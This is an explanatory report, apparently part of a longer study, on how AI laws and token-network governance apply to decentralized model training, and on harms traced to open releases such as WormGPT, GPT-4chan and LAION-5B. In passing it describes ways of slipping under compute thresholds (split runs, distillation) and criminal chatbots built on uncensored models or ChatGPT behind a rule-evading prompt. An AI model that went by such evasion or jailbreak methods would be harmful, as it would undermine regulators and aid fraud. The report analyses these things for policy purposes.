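The table applies the AI Act and the two state laws to four kinds of project. It leaves out California's training-data law and the federal framework.

| Project | EU AI Act | California and New York | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | General-purpose, but about 21 times below the systemic-risk line. Needs a copyright policy and a data summary, and more if it fails the open-source conditions | About 208 times below 10²⁶, so no frontier duties | Covenant AI, which ran the training and published the model |
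| A university architecture with no large training run | Exempt as research. After a commercial release, could be covered because of its abilities | None, however capable it is | The university or lead researcher |
| A small company fine-tuning a large open model | Usually no duties as a model provider below a third of the original compute | None, because the company has not itself used 10²⁶ operations | The company for its changes, the original developer for the original model |
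| An AGI network with no single owner | Depends on its abilities and compute. The coordinator is usually the provider | Depends on whether contributors count as one developer | Possibly a foundation or leading token holders, but unsettled |

Decentralized training would have to grow considerably to change the first row. If it went back to growing about fivefold a year, its recent pace, the largest run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP about two years after Covenant-72B and 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over three. Even then, California would require a network to publish a safety framework only if it had more than $500 million in revenue.

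The second row shows that the EU and the states treat a breakthrough that needs little computing differently. If Hyperon reached AGI on ordinary machines, as Goertzel hopes, the European Commission could designate it as a systemic risk, but SB 53 would not apply. However, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

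An agent such as OmegaClaw doesn't fit neatly into any row, because it combines Hyperon's reasoning engines with a language model that somebody else trained. Under the EU's AI Act, it is an AI system built on a model. The Act exempts most open-source systems, but open-source chatbots must still tell users they are talking to a machine. That rule took effect in August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

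### The case for compute thresholds

Regulating developers according to how much compute they use exempts small ones almost by design. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, defends the method in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. More training compute generally produces more capable models, which can do more harm. Developers can calculate the amount before training, so they know which rules will apply, and regulators can check it afterwards from billing records and hardware. Because large runs are expensive, a developer that crosses a high threshold can usually afford lawyers and safety staff.

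The article also argues against a low compute threshold. Only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP by 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of writing. None of the smaller general-purpose models had posed extreme risks, and regulators who had to examine them all would have less time for the most dangerous models.

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites a 2024 estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that a training run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $7 million to $10 million, and one at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $70 million to $100 million. Nous Research had raised $50 million by mid-2025, enough for at least five runs at the EU threshold but not for one at California's. The best-funded independent projects could therefore afford to train a model that the EU presumes to pose a systemic risk. Pluralis, with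 $7.6 million, would have had to spend all its money on one such model.

A regulator could instead test every model's abilities, but according to the article, testers disagree on methods, a developer can choose tests that flatter its model or hide its abilities, and results come only after the developer has paid for training. Thorough testing is also expensive, so requiring it of everyone would hurt small groups most. The Institute proposes using compute as a first filter and then testing the models above the threshold.

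### The case against

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that thresholds go out of date however regulators adjust them. He pointed out that computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers start-ups. If regulators raise it to exempt them, they miss small models that have become as capable as earlier large ones. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, models with 8 billion parameters matched its original version on important tests. Ball also noted that OpenAI's then-new reasoning models improved when they had more time to work on a question, which requires computing that a training threshold doesn't include.

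The Institute's own figures support much of this. It cites research finding that better algorithms improve models as much as doubling training compute every nine months would. At that rate, abilities that once took 10²⁵ FLOP, the European systemic-risk threshold, would take 10²³ FLOP, the lower threshold, after five years. Improvements after the main training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. With a thirtyfold gain, a model trained with as much compute as Covenant-72B would perform like one trained with 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the compute counted under the law would barely change.

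Distillation leaves another gap. Harned suggested that a company could keep a large teacher model off the European market and sell only a smaller student trained on its answers. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total need not include the computing used to train the teacher, though it must include the computing used to generate any private training data. If the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the student 5 × 10²⁴, the student is below the threshold even if it is nearly as capable. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 covered some distilled models for this reason.

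Specialized models can be dangerous with very little computing power. The Institute describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers set to look for poisonous molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours, it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, addressed this type of risk with a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, one-thousandth of its general threshold.

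Ball's other objection was that developers could split a training run among data centres so that each part stayed too small to notice. Two rules proposed at the time would have made cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing to train a large model. A developer could have avoided the check by dividing the work among three or four providers. In 2024, Ball considered it unproven that a run could span data centres with different owners. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B have since shown that it can, though on a small scale.

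Splitting a training run doesn't change how much computing legally counts toward it, because the Commission's guidelines require a developer that averages or merges several models to count the computing behind all of them. Splitting therefore helps a developer evade a threshold only if it goes undetected. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking for groups of machines that regularly exchange large amounts of data, but a developer could disguise the pattern by varying the timing of the exchanges. This is a problem with enforcing the threshold rather than with the threshold itself, and it matters more for a large company or a state with something to hide than for networks that announce their runs in advance.

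Fine-tuning is the more serious weakness for independent projects. Decentralized networks would need 21 times their record compute to reach the EU threshold, but a small company can download a model already above it and change its behaviour for a tiny fraction of the original cost. The Institute suggests that open models may deserve a lower threshold for some rules, because others can train them further and nobody can recall them. The EU does the opposite, giving open models an exemption below 10²⁵. The exemption makes sense as a way to encourage research but is hard to justify on safety grounds.

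Ball accepted that thresholds were a reasonable way to identify the models the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years. The disagreement with the Institute is therefore partly about how long a rule should last. Both think a fixed threshold will eventually fail. The Institute wants regulators to keep revising the threshold, while Ball doubts that governments can control the spread of AI and wants them to build institutions that can cope with it.

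### Who answers for a network without an owner

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider", the person, company or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If a collaborative or consortium has a model built by different people, the provider under the Commission's guidelines is usually the coordinator, but may be the collaborative itself, depending on the case. Lawyers at Freshfields read the guidelines the same way, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that contracts between the members may matter.

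This rule applies to more of today's networks than their rhetoric suggests. Covenant AI designed the training run, chose the data and published Covenant-72B under its own name, so it is clearly the model's provider, even though strangers supplied the machines. It would still be the provider after leaving Bittensor, because the duties apply to the model rather than the network. A miner who only processed some of the training text would not be the provider. Goertzel's plan for an AGI network includes a foundation to look after its mission and code, which would give regulators an organization to contact.

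The laws are hard to apply to a network that has no foundation, accepts anonymous contributors and changes its software by token vote. Suppose 200 people each contribute 10²⁴ operations to one model. Together they have used 2 × 10²⁶, twice California's threshold, but each has used only 1% of that threshold. Whether anyone is a frontier developer depends on whether the law treats them as one person. SB 1047 explicitly addressed this by defining a person to include any group acting in concert. The revenue test would be even harder to apply. *California SB 53* (2025) defines affiliates by control, and strangers on a network don't control one another, so the state couldn't simply add up their incomes.

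European regulators would face a more practical difficulty with the systemic-risk part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires a company to say who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), management bodies must make sure these people have enough money, staff and computing power. A decentralized network could elect people to those roles, but a token vote can't easily guarantee them a budget or access to other people's machines.

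American courts have already held ownerless networks in finance legally responsible. In 2023 a federal court in California ruled against Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by its token holders. Its founders had handed over control partly in the hope of escaping regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had served its lawsuit through the platform's help chat and online forum. Nobody appeared for the DAO, and the court treated it as an association that the agency could sue. The court fined the DAO $643,542 and ordered it and any companies hosting its website to take the site down.

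In 2024 another California judge let an investor's lawsuit proceed on the theory that Lido DAO, a cryptocurrency service, was a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. The judge kept three large investment firms in the case because they had allegedly helped run the service, and dismissed a fourth whose involvement was less clear. This was an early ruling on the investor's allegations, and the judge did not decide whether they were true. If other courts follow it, anonymity may shift the risk onto whoever is rich and easy to find. Well-known funds that hold many tokens and vote with them would then have a reason to care about a network's safety, or to stop voting.

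Court cases over Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, show the limits of this approach. The service runs partly on programs that nobody can alter or switch off. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the US Treasury couldn't sanction those programs under a law about property, because nobody owned them. Yet in 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the service's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. A government could therefore punish the people who built an AGI network and still have no legal or technical means of stopping it.

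Projects can also choose to become legal persons. Since 2024, Wyoming has let decentralized networks register as nonprofit associations, which can sign contracts, pay taxes and face lawsuits, while their members are generally not liable for the association's debts. Registering would settle who the developer is, but a victim could recover only from the association's own assets.

### Laws that need no threshold

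A project that no AI statute covers can still be sued or prosecuted. In an American negligence case, the victim must usually show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused foreseeable harm. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that courts could use training compute as one sign of what was foreseeable. Courts might also find that a developer's voluntary safety promises created a duty to keep them. Consumer law prohibits misleading claims about a product, including its safety.

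A company that publishes a safety framework and ignores it has made a false statement, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise publishing nothing. California's frontier law requires the largest developers to publish a framework, but independent projects can still stay silent. Silence gives a project little protection in a negligence case, however, if it skipped an inexpensive test that other developers routinely run and that would have revealed the danger.

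Europe's new rules on defective products apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and cover software, including AI. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software. Businesses that use independent models therefore have a reason to prefer suppliers that document their testing.

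Criminal law mostly punishes the person who misuses a model. American law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent crime or knows that a particular pupil plans one. Publishing a general model that happens to contain such knowledge would rarely meet that test. A developer who learned of a specific plot and kept helping would be much more likely to meet it.

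Securities law can also apply to token networks. Under a test that the US Supreme Court set in 1946, an investment contract, which is a type of security, exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The Securities and Exchange Commission applied this test to a decentralized network, The DAO, in 2017 and concluded that its tokens were securities. If a network's token qualifies, its promoters may have to register it and disclose the risks to buyers, and lying to those buyers is fraud. These disclosures protect buyers of the token, so promoters would have to mention a dangerous model only if it threatened the investment.

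## How token networks have governed themselves

Few laws that apply to token networks would require them to test or withdraw a model, so for now those decisions depend on each network's own rules. Bittensor and the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance have both had public crises that revealed much about who controls them. For safety, it matters who can change the rules, who can stop a system, and whether anyone has used either power because of what a model could do.

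### The theft of July 2024

At 7:06 p.m. UTC on 2 July 2024, a thief began emptying the wallets of Bittensor users. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the timeline from the Opentensor Foundation, which developed the network. The foundation noticed an unusual volume of transfers at 7:26. At 7:41 it put the machines that add blocks to the chain behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. By then the thief had taken about 32,000 TAO, Bittensor's token, worth $8 million.

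*Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), by Manifold, a company working on the Bittensor network, describes how somebody used leaked credentials to upload a fake version of the network's software to a public code library. The fake version copied users' private keys. People who downloaded it in late May lost their tokens weeks later, though the blockchain itself was sound. Manifold helped to trap some of the stolen money at a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains.

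The foundation could halt the chain 35 minutes after the first theft because it controlled the machines and didn't need a vote. It still controlled them in February 2026, according to the roadmap Bittensor (2026) published that month. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* reported that the foundation planned in April to spread the machines among several organizations within six months. The list of upgrades Bittensor has published since July includes no such change.

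Bittensor therefore has an off switch, but only for its ledger. Miners run AI models on their own machines, so halting the chain wouldn't delete a model or prevent anyone from using it. A halt would do more to disrupt a training run in progress, because participants are there to earn tokens and would probably leave if payments stopped for long.

### Covenant AI's departure

Covenant AI finished training Covenant-72B on 10 March 2026, according to *Bittensor's Conviction Test* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026). The model won praise from outside the cryptocurrency world, and the price of TAO rose by more than half in two weeks.

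On 9 April, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced on X that the company was leaving Bittensor, as The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare called the network's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie". Three keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, approve upgrades to the network, and Dare alleged that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, effectively controlled them. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending the flow of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets, removing its power to moderate its own chat channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and selling tokens to pressure the company.

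Steeves answered these four charges the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because they weren't running, and that the sale had reduced the subnets' payments as anyone's sale would. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting critical posts. He said he didn't know what the infrastructure charge meant, and he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

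Both accounts of the payments could be true. At the time, a subnet's share of new tokens depended on how much TAO flowed into and out of it, according to Bittensor's roadmap. A large holder could therefore cut a subnet's income by selling, without any special privilege. Steeves said his sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. The owner of another subnet, who defended Steeves, put them at about 5% of his holdings, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*. The two percentages may measure different things, and neither shows how much income Covenant AI lost.

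The network's own documents support part of Dare's charge about control. Its February roadmap describes the keyholders as trusted developers appointed by the foundation, any two of whom can authorize a change. A very small group could therefore change the rules, even though BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reported that Steeves had become an ordinary participant in February and that no central entity could override the network's decisions. The roadmap doesn't prove that Steeves told the group's members what to do.

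Dare's conduct made the accusations easier to dismiss. Within hours of the announcement, he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, according to TAO Daily, which covers Bittensor for its community. Critics called the sale a "rug pull", in which a project's founder cashes out and abandons the other investors. TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* recorded a later low near $253, a loss of about 25%, or close to $900 million in market value. Because the sale and the accusations came within hours of each other, the price drop doesn't show which worried investors more.

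The dispute was about money, chat channels and control. None of the reported accusations or replies concerned what Covenant AI's models could do or whether anyone had tested them.

### The rule for locking stake

Steeves responded to the departure by changing who can own a subnet. An owner's key had been permanent, so an owner who left could keep collecting 18% of the subnet's new tokens. On a call covered by TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade Here Are His Answers*, Steeves described this as a gap in the protocol. He had promised a new ownership rule on the night Dare left, and a proposal, BIT-0011, was ready three days later, according to TAO Daily's *Locked Stake & Conviction*.

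Under the rule, people lock up a subnet's tokens for a time and earn a score called conviction. Learn Bittensor, the network's documentation site, explains that the holder with the highest score can take over as the subnet's owner. The first version went live in late May without such takeovers. TAO Daily's *Conviction is live. Here's how to track which subnets are locking up* reported that existing owners received full credit immediately, while other people's scores grew gradually. Subnets less than a year old would be exempt from takeovers.

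The original plan required a challenge to have backing from 10% of the tokens in holders' hands. Conviction-based ownership arrived in July, and in August the developers changed the test so that a single key needed 18%. On a subnet with 2 million eligible tokens, a challenger would need a score of about 360,000 and would also have to beat the current owner. According to Bittensor's release notes, the change restored the cost of a takeover after another upgrade that month had lowered it.

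Bittensor used its most centralized power to introduce the takeover rule, which made subnet ownership less permanent. Switching on takeovers required a privileged transaction, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Only the Triumvirate can authorize such transactions, and token holders did not vote on the rule.

The rule could help or harm safety, because a subnet's owner decides what its miners do and how validators score them. Investors could use the rule to replace an owner who released dangerous models, but a wealthy buyer could use it to take over a subnet that tested its models for dangerous knowledge and remove the test. BlockEden.xyz raises the possibility of hostile takeovers and suspects that only funds and well-financed teams could lock enough tokens to win.

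Covenant AI's old training subnet carried on under the team that made Teutonic-I, which didn't report any tests for dangerous capabilities either.

### How concentrated the stake is

Whoever holds a majority of the stake in a subnet can largely determine its scores, so it matters how concentrated the stake is. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets then active. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets, or fewer than ten in a subnet of 1,000, together held a majority of the stake.

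The 90% figure probably overstates how unequal the voting power is. It includes miners, who can work with little stake and don't set the scores. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median share of 66%. A big validator's stake may also include tokens from many backers who could move them elsewhere. But one person can own several wallets, which would make the real concentration higher than recorded.

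Lui and Sun also found that validators' rewards had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with their stake, where 1 would be a perfect match. Miners' pay had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.30 with the network's measure of quality. Adding a safety test to the scores may therefore do little to improve safety, because miners have less reason to care about a score that barely affects their income.

As a remedy, Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's influence at that of a wallet at the 88th percentile of stake. They calculate that an attacker would then need a larger coalition to gain a majority. But Bittensor has no record of who owns each wallet, so a rich holder could get around the cap by dividing tokens among several wallets.

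Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company. Their data end the day before a major upgrade changed how the network values subnets. They found that larger and older subnets were less concentrated, so stake may have spread since then. Bittensor had 128 active subnets by March 2026, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), so at least half of them were not in the study.

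Other token networks have similar problems. Many call themselves decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, and hold votes through software on a blockchain. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites research that found participation in such votes averaged 6.3% and the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2% of the voting power. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examined 48 DAOs and traced part of the concentration to registering, staking and delegating tokens, which designers had introduced to improve security or increase participation.

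### Bittensor's planned voting system

Bittensor explained in December 2024 that a majority of its Senate, a voting body made up of the largest validators with delegated stake, had to approve any proposal from the Triumvirate. The developers have since removed the Senate from the software. Until a replacement arrives, the keyholders have fewer formal limits on their power than they did in 2024.

Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, describes the replacement, in which only a selected group of up to 20 proposers can submit a change. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* reported in February that the foundation mainly controlled the proposers' accounts, while Bittensor's later documentation calls the proposers community members. If two of the three keyholders approve a proposal, up to 32 large validators and subnet owners have between one and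 two days to review it. The change then takes effect automatically unless at least 51% of them vote against it, which means 17 votes when all 32 seats are filled.

The reviewers also seem to have lost the power to rotate members of the Triumvirate. In the February version, each of the two reviewing groups could replace one member every six months. The August plan has no such rotation. Replacing a keyholder would go through the same process as any other privileged change, so two keyholders could keep each other in office.

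The new system would make it harder for one person to abuse the power to halt the chain, but it would also be slower in an emergency. The keyholders would have seven days to vote and the review could last two more, so a decision could take up to nine days. If 24 of the 32 reviewers supported a proposal, it would take effect at the next block, but someone would have to reach them all first. The foundation didn't have to consult anyone in July 2024. Once independent organizations run the chain and this system controls upgrades, nobody will be able to repeat that 35-minute halt alone.

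In April Steeves promised decentralized governance before the end of 2026. By early December the list of upgrades still didn't include it.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

The ASI Alliance began as a merger of tokens, while the organizations behind them stayed separate. In March 2024 SingularityNET announced the merger with Fetch.ai, which builds software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a data marketplace. Holders of the SingularityNET and Fetch.ai tokens approved it in votes that April. Fetch.ai's token, FET, became the common currency, and holders of Ocean's token, OCEAN, could exchange each one for about 0.433 FET.

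In October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation resigned from the alliance and withdrew the directors it had appointed. It planned to buy back OCEAN with profits from businesses based on its technology. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, then accused Ocean of converting about 661 million OCEAN intended for its community into FET and moving most of the proceeds to an exchange and a trading firm. At the agreed rate, that much OCEAN would have bought 286 million FET, worth more than $100 million. Ocean denied wrongdoing and said that a separate legal entity held the tokens. In November Fetch.ai and three token holders sued in a federal court in New York, alleging that Ocean had misled investors about the independence of OceanDAO, the body that was supposed to control the community's tokens.

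Token holders had approved the merger, but their vote couldn't stop a member from leaving or settle the question of who owned the disputed tokens, which went to an ordinary court. As with Covenant AI, the dispute was about money and control and had no visible connection to AI safety.

According to the ASI Alliance, FET holders vote on Deep Funding grants, which applicants receive in stages as they reach agreed milestones. This gives holders some influence over research, since they could favour safety projects or refuse to fund a risky one, but they have no comparable vote on whether SingularityNET should release a new version of Hyperon. The alliance's description of its alignment work mentions research led by SingularityNET and no role for token holders.

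Voting by delegated stake on ASI:Chain, the alliance's planned blockchain, could give FET holders more control over the infrastructure than they have now. But delegation is one of the features that concentrate power in the 48 DAOs. It would also be unclear whether a vote could stop an AI system running on the chain or only change the chain's software.

Ben Goertzel's new organization, OpenBGI, would divide control differently. A foundation would be in charge of its mission and code, and a separate business, OpenBGI Labs, would set up joint ventures in fields such as medicine and robotics. SingularityNET and the alliance would provide the decentralized network and, where necessary, the tokens. In his recruiting post for the project, Goertzel writes that nobody should trust any single party, including him, with the first human-level AI.

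Goertzel dismisses OpenAI's early structure as a company attached to a nonprofit with "no money and no teeth". OpenBGI would also pair a foundation with a company that needs investors. To avoid the same weakness, its foundation would need its own income and the legal power to overrule Labs. Goertzel doesn't explain how it would get either, or who would choose its directors.

### Votes on dangerous capabilities

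| Network | Who can change the rules | Who can stop a system | Any vote or rule on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor now | Two of three keyholders for the network; owners for their subnets | The foundation can halt the chain, but not models on miners' machines | None known |
| Bittensor as planned | The keyholders, unless most of up to 32 reviewers object | No single organization, once others run the chain | None in the plan |
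| ASI Alliance | Each member for its own project; FET holders choose grants | Each member for services on its own machines | None known |
| ASI:Chain (planned) | Voters with delegated stake, after a delay | Not settled | None announced |
| OpenBGI (planned) | A foundation, within a mission that nobody can revoke | The foundation or Labs for their own services, but nobody for copies of the code | None announced |

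The empty last column is consistent with the wider field. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of projects that combine the two technologies, concludes that developers have explored community governance of AI alignment but have not put it into practice. One obstacle is that the values of many different people are hard to combine. Two other projects in the survey, Modulus Labs and Giza, are considering DAOs for networks that can prove a model ran correctly, but their governance covers technical settings, not the models themselves.

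Bittensor's developers write protective rules when money is at risk. A planned feature for trading bundles of subnet tokens limits daily turnover to 10% of a bundle's value and has switches for freezing trades. Another upcoming release adds wallets that quantum computers shouldn't be able to break. The upgrades since July contain no similar protections for AI models.

Validators can score a subnet so that the network destroys its new tokens instead of paying them to miners. The February roadmap calls this "policing" and describes it as a response to owners who secretly pay themselves or run a Ponzi scheme. Validators could use the same power to cut off a subnet that trained a dangerous model, although they would first have to agree on what counts as dangerous and how to test for it.

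These networks have had little reason to hurry toward an agreement, because Covenant-72B was roughly as capable as a model from 2023. But one will be harder to reach after a network has trained a dangerous model, because the network's owner and miners will then have income to lose.

### The case for open quarrels

Bittensor's supporters see the Covenant AI affair as an example of accountability. Prominent subnet owners rejected Dare's account and promised to stay, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. TAO Times' *Breaking of the Covenant* argued that the departure had united the network. Steeves treated the episode as a stress test and thanked Dare for "helping further Bittensor's decentralization".

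Most of these witnesses owned tokens or wrote for people who did, so they had an interest in calming investors, but they have a point. Dare could accuse the co-founder in public and take the team and its research elsewhere without asking permission. Researchers who fall out with the head of a frontier lab can resign and complain, but they can't take the company's model with them. Steeves had to answer within a day, and anyone could look up Dare's token sales on the public ledger. The developers then changed the ownership rule in less than four months.

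But this kind of accountability protects investors. Someone harmed by a model may have no tokens to sell, and the price of TAO wouldn't necessarily fall if a subnet released a model that was useful to criminals. It might even rise if the model attracted enough users. The freedom to leave also makes any safety rule harder to enforce. A team that disliked a test for dangerous capabilities could leave with its model, as Covenant AI did, and the other token holders now know how much such a departure can cost them.

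## Harms and incidents traced to independent releases

The crises at Bittensor and the ASI Alliance were about stolen or disputed tokens. Independent projects have done clearer harm to outsiders through a few earlier releases and through AI agents that people run on their own computers. Some of the cases that caused the most alarm involved little provable harm. A small image generator has probably done more damage than any of the chatbots.

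### GPT-J and a chatbot for criminals

EleutherAI released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in early 2022. Both were base models that had not been trained to refuse requests. EleutherAI's volunteers wanted to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper but offered only through its own servers.

EleutherAI's post *Why Release a Large Language Model?* gives three reasons for doing so. First, safety researchers need the weights to study how large models work internally. Second, OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the paper, which showed that enlarging a known design works. If volunteers with donated computers could repeat the result, so could any well-funded attacker. Third, withholding models would not fix society's vulnerability to disinformation, which troll farms already exploit cheaply.

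EleutherAI also said in the post that it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. A quadrillion is 50,000 times as many parameters as GPT-NeoX has, so this policy did not affect any release the group was likely to make.

Research since then supports the first reason. Outside researchers used GPT-J in influential work on finding and editing facts inside a model, and EleutherAI itself later studied data filtering. The second reason doesn't apply to attackers who can't afford to train a model but can download one.

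One such person may have been a Portuguese programmer who in 2023 began selling WormGPT, a chatbot for "all sorts of illegal stuff", on a hacking forum for €500 to €5,000. The seller told Krebs on Security (2023) that it ran on GPT-J and had about 200 paying customers. At those prices, sales would have brought in between €100,000 and €1 million. SlashNext, a security company, used WormGPT to write an email meant to trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the results "unsettling". Commenters on the Krebs article thought the email had all the usual warning signs of a scam.

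The evidence that WormGPT was especially dangerous came mostly from its seller and from a company that sells protection against phishing emails. But the seller admitted that WormGPT was no different from other uncensored chatbots, or from ChatGPT with a prompt that gets around its rules. Sophos, another security company, searched four criminal forums and found that many users doubted such tools or suspected they were scams. The claim that WormGPT was built on GPT-J also rests largely on the seller's word, and Unit 42, a security research group, says only that it was "reportedly" built on that model.

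After bad publicity, the seller blocked some topics, including ransomware and financial crime, but still promised forum users malware that antivirus programs would miss. EleutherAI could not impose similar blocks on downloaded copies of GPT-J.

Later sellers reused the name for products built on larger companies' models. In 2025, Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks found that one version ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and another on Grok, which xAI hosts. Criminals could therefore replace GPT-J with a better model, open or closed. GPT-J's release probably helped the first seller start cheaply but made little lasting difference.

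### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber who explains AI research, trained GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism and other abuse. Bots running the new model, GPT-4chan, then posed as people on the board and, according to The Gradient, posted more than 30,000 messages in a few days. Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, with a warning that it would produce hateful text.

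Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face beforehand, but the site had not finished the feature it needed to restrict downloads. In *Decision to Post*, a thread KCramer opened on the model's page, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He said that after much internal debate the company had kept the model up for researchers but switched off its online demo. As complaints continued, Hugging Face rushed out the restriction feature, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

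Delangue's reasons for keeping the model included its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. GPT-4chan did slightly better than GPT-3, and Kilcher called it more truthful. But The Gradient pointed out that on the multiple-choice version, all these models did worse than random guessing because they had learned the misconceptions the test was designed to catch. Training on 4chan probably raised the model's score by making it forget some of them and answer more randomly, and by that logic, training on strings of random characters would have raised it even more.

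Kilcher challenged critics to name a concrete harm that other free models couldn't also cause. They replied that abuse does cumulative damage, like passive smoking, and that the people on the board, some of them teenagers, had never agreed to be in an experiment. According to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*, 360 people signed a statement that the project "does not meet any test of reasonableness". Nobody seems to have traced a later hate campaign to the downloaded copies. But Kilcher required researchers to email him for the bots' conversation logs, and he could have restricted access to the model in the same way.

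### Abuse images in an open dataset

In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, one of the first good image generators that anyone could download. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel's team at Stanford identified 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media.

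LAION (2023) said it had filtered the list for illegal material before publishing it. The confirmed cases amount to about one link in 5.8 million. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* reported an earlier message in which LAION admitted that it couldn't guarantee all illegal content was gone.

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it, but had no way to make them do so. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop it spreading, when no central authority hosts the data. The pictures themselves were on thousands of other websites.

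The cleaned version appeared in August 2024. LAION compared the links with 16.2 million digital fingerprints of known abuse images and web addresses from two child-protection organizations, and with 3,114 more from Thiel (LAION, 2024). Nobody at LAION had to look at the pictures. The group removed 2,236 matching links, along with 65 million other entries that its software rated very likely to be unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious keywords. People who want the new version must give their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

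LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on links to suspected abuse images, since many of the links were probably dead. But that limit covers only images the organizations had already catalogued, and an exact fingerprint doesn't match a resized copy.

LAION also complained that it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the people who can fix a fault before telling the public. Earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links sooner.

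### What people did with Stable Diffusion

The most serious harm described in this section came from models trained on LAION's data. University researchers in Munich developed one of these models, Stable Diffusion, with two start-ups, Runway and Stability AI. Its licence forbade using it to exploit children, and the software came with a filter that users could switch off.

Offenders adapted Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. A case study by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, published by Partnership on AI (2024), reported that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular tool for this in dark-web communities. Thorn blamed the abuse images in the training data, and also the mix of adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, which a model can learn to combine. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making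 such material.

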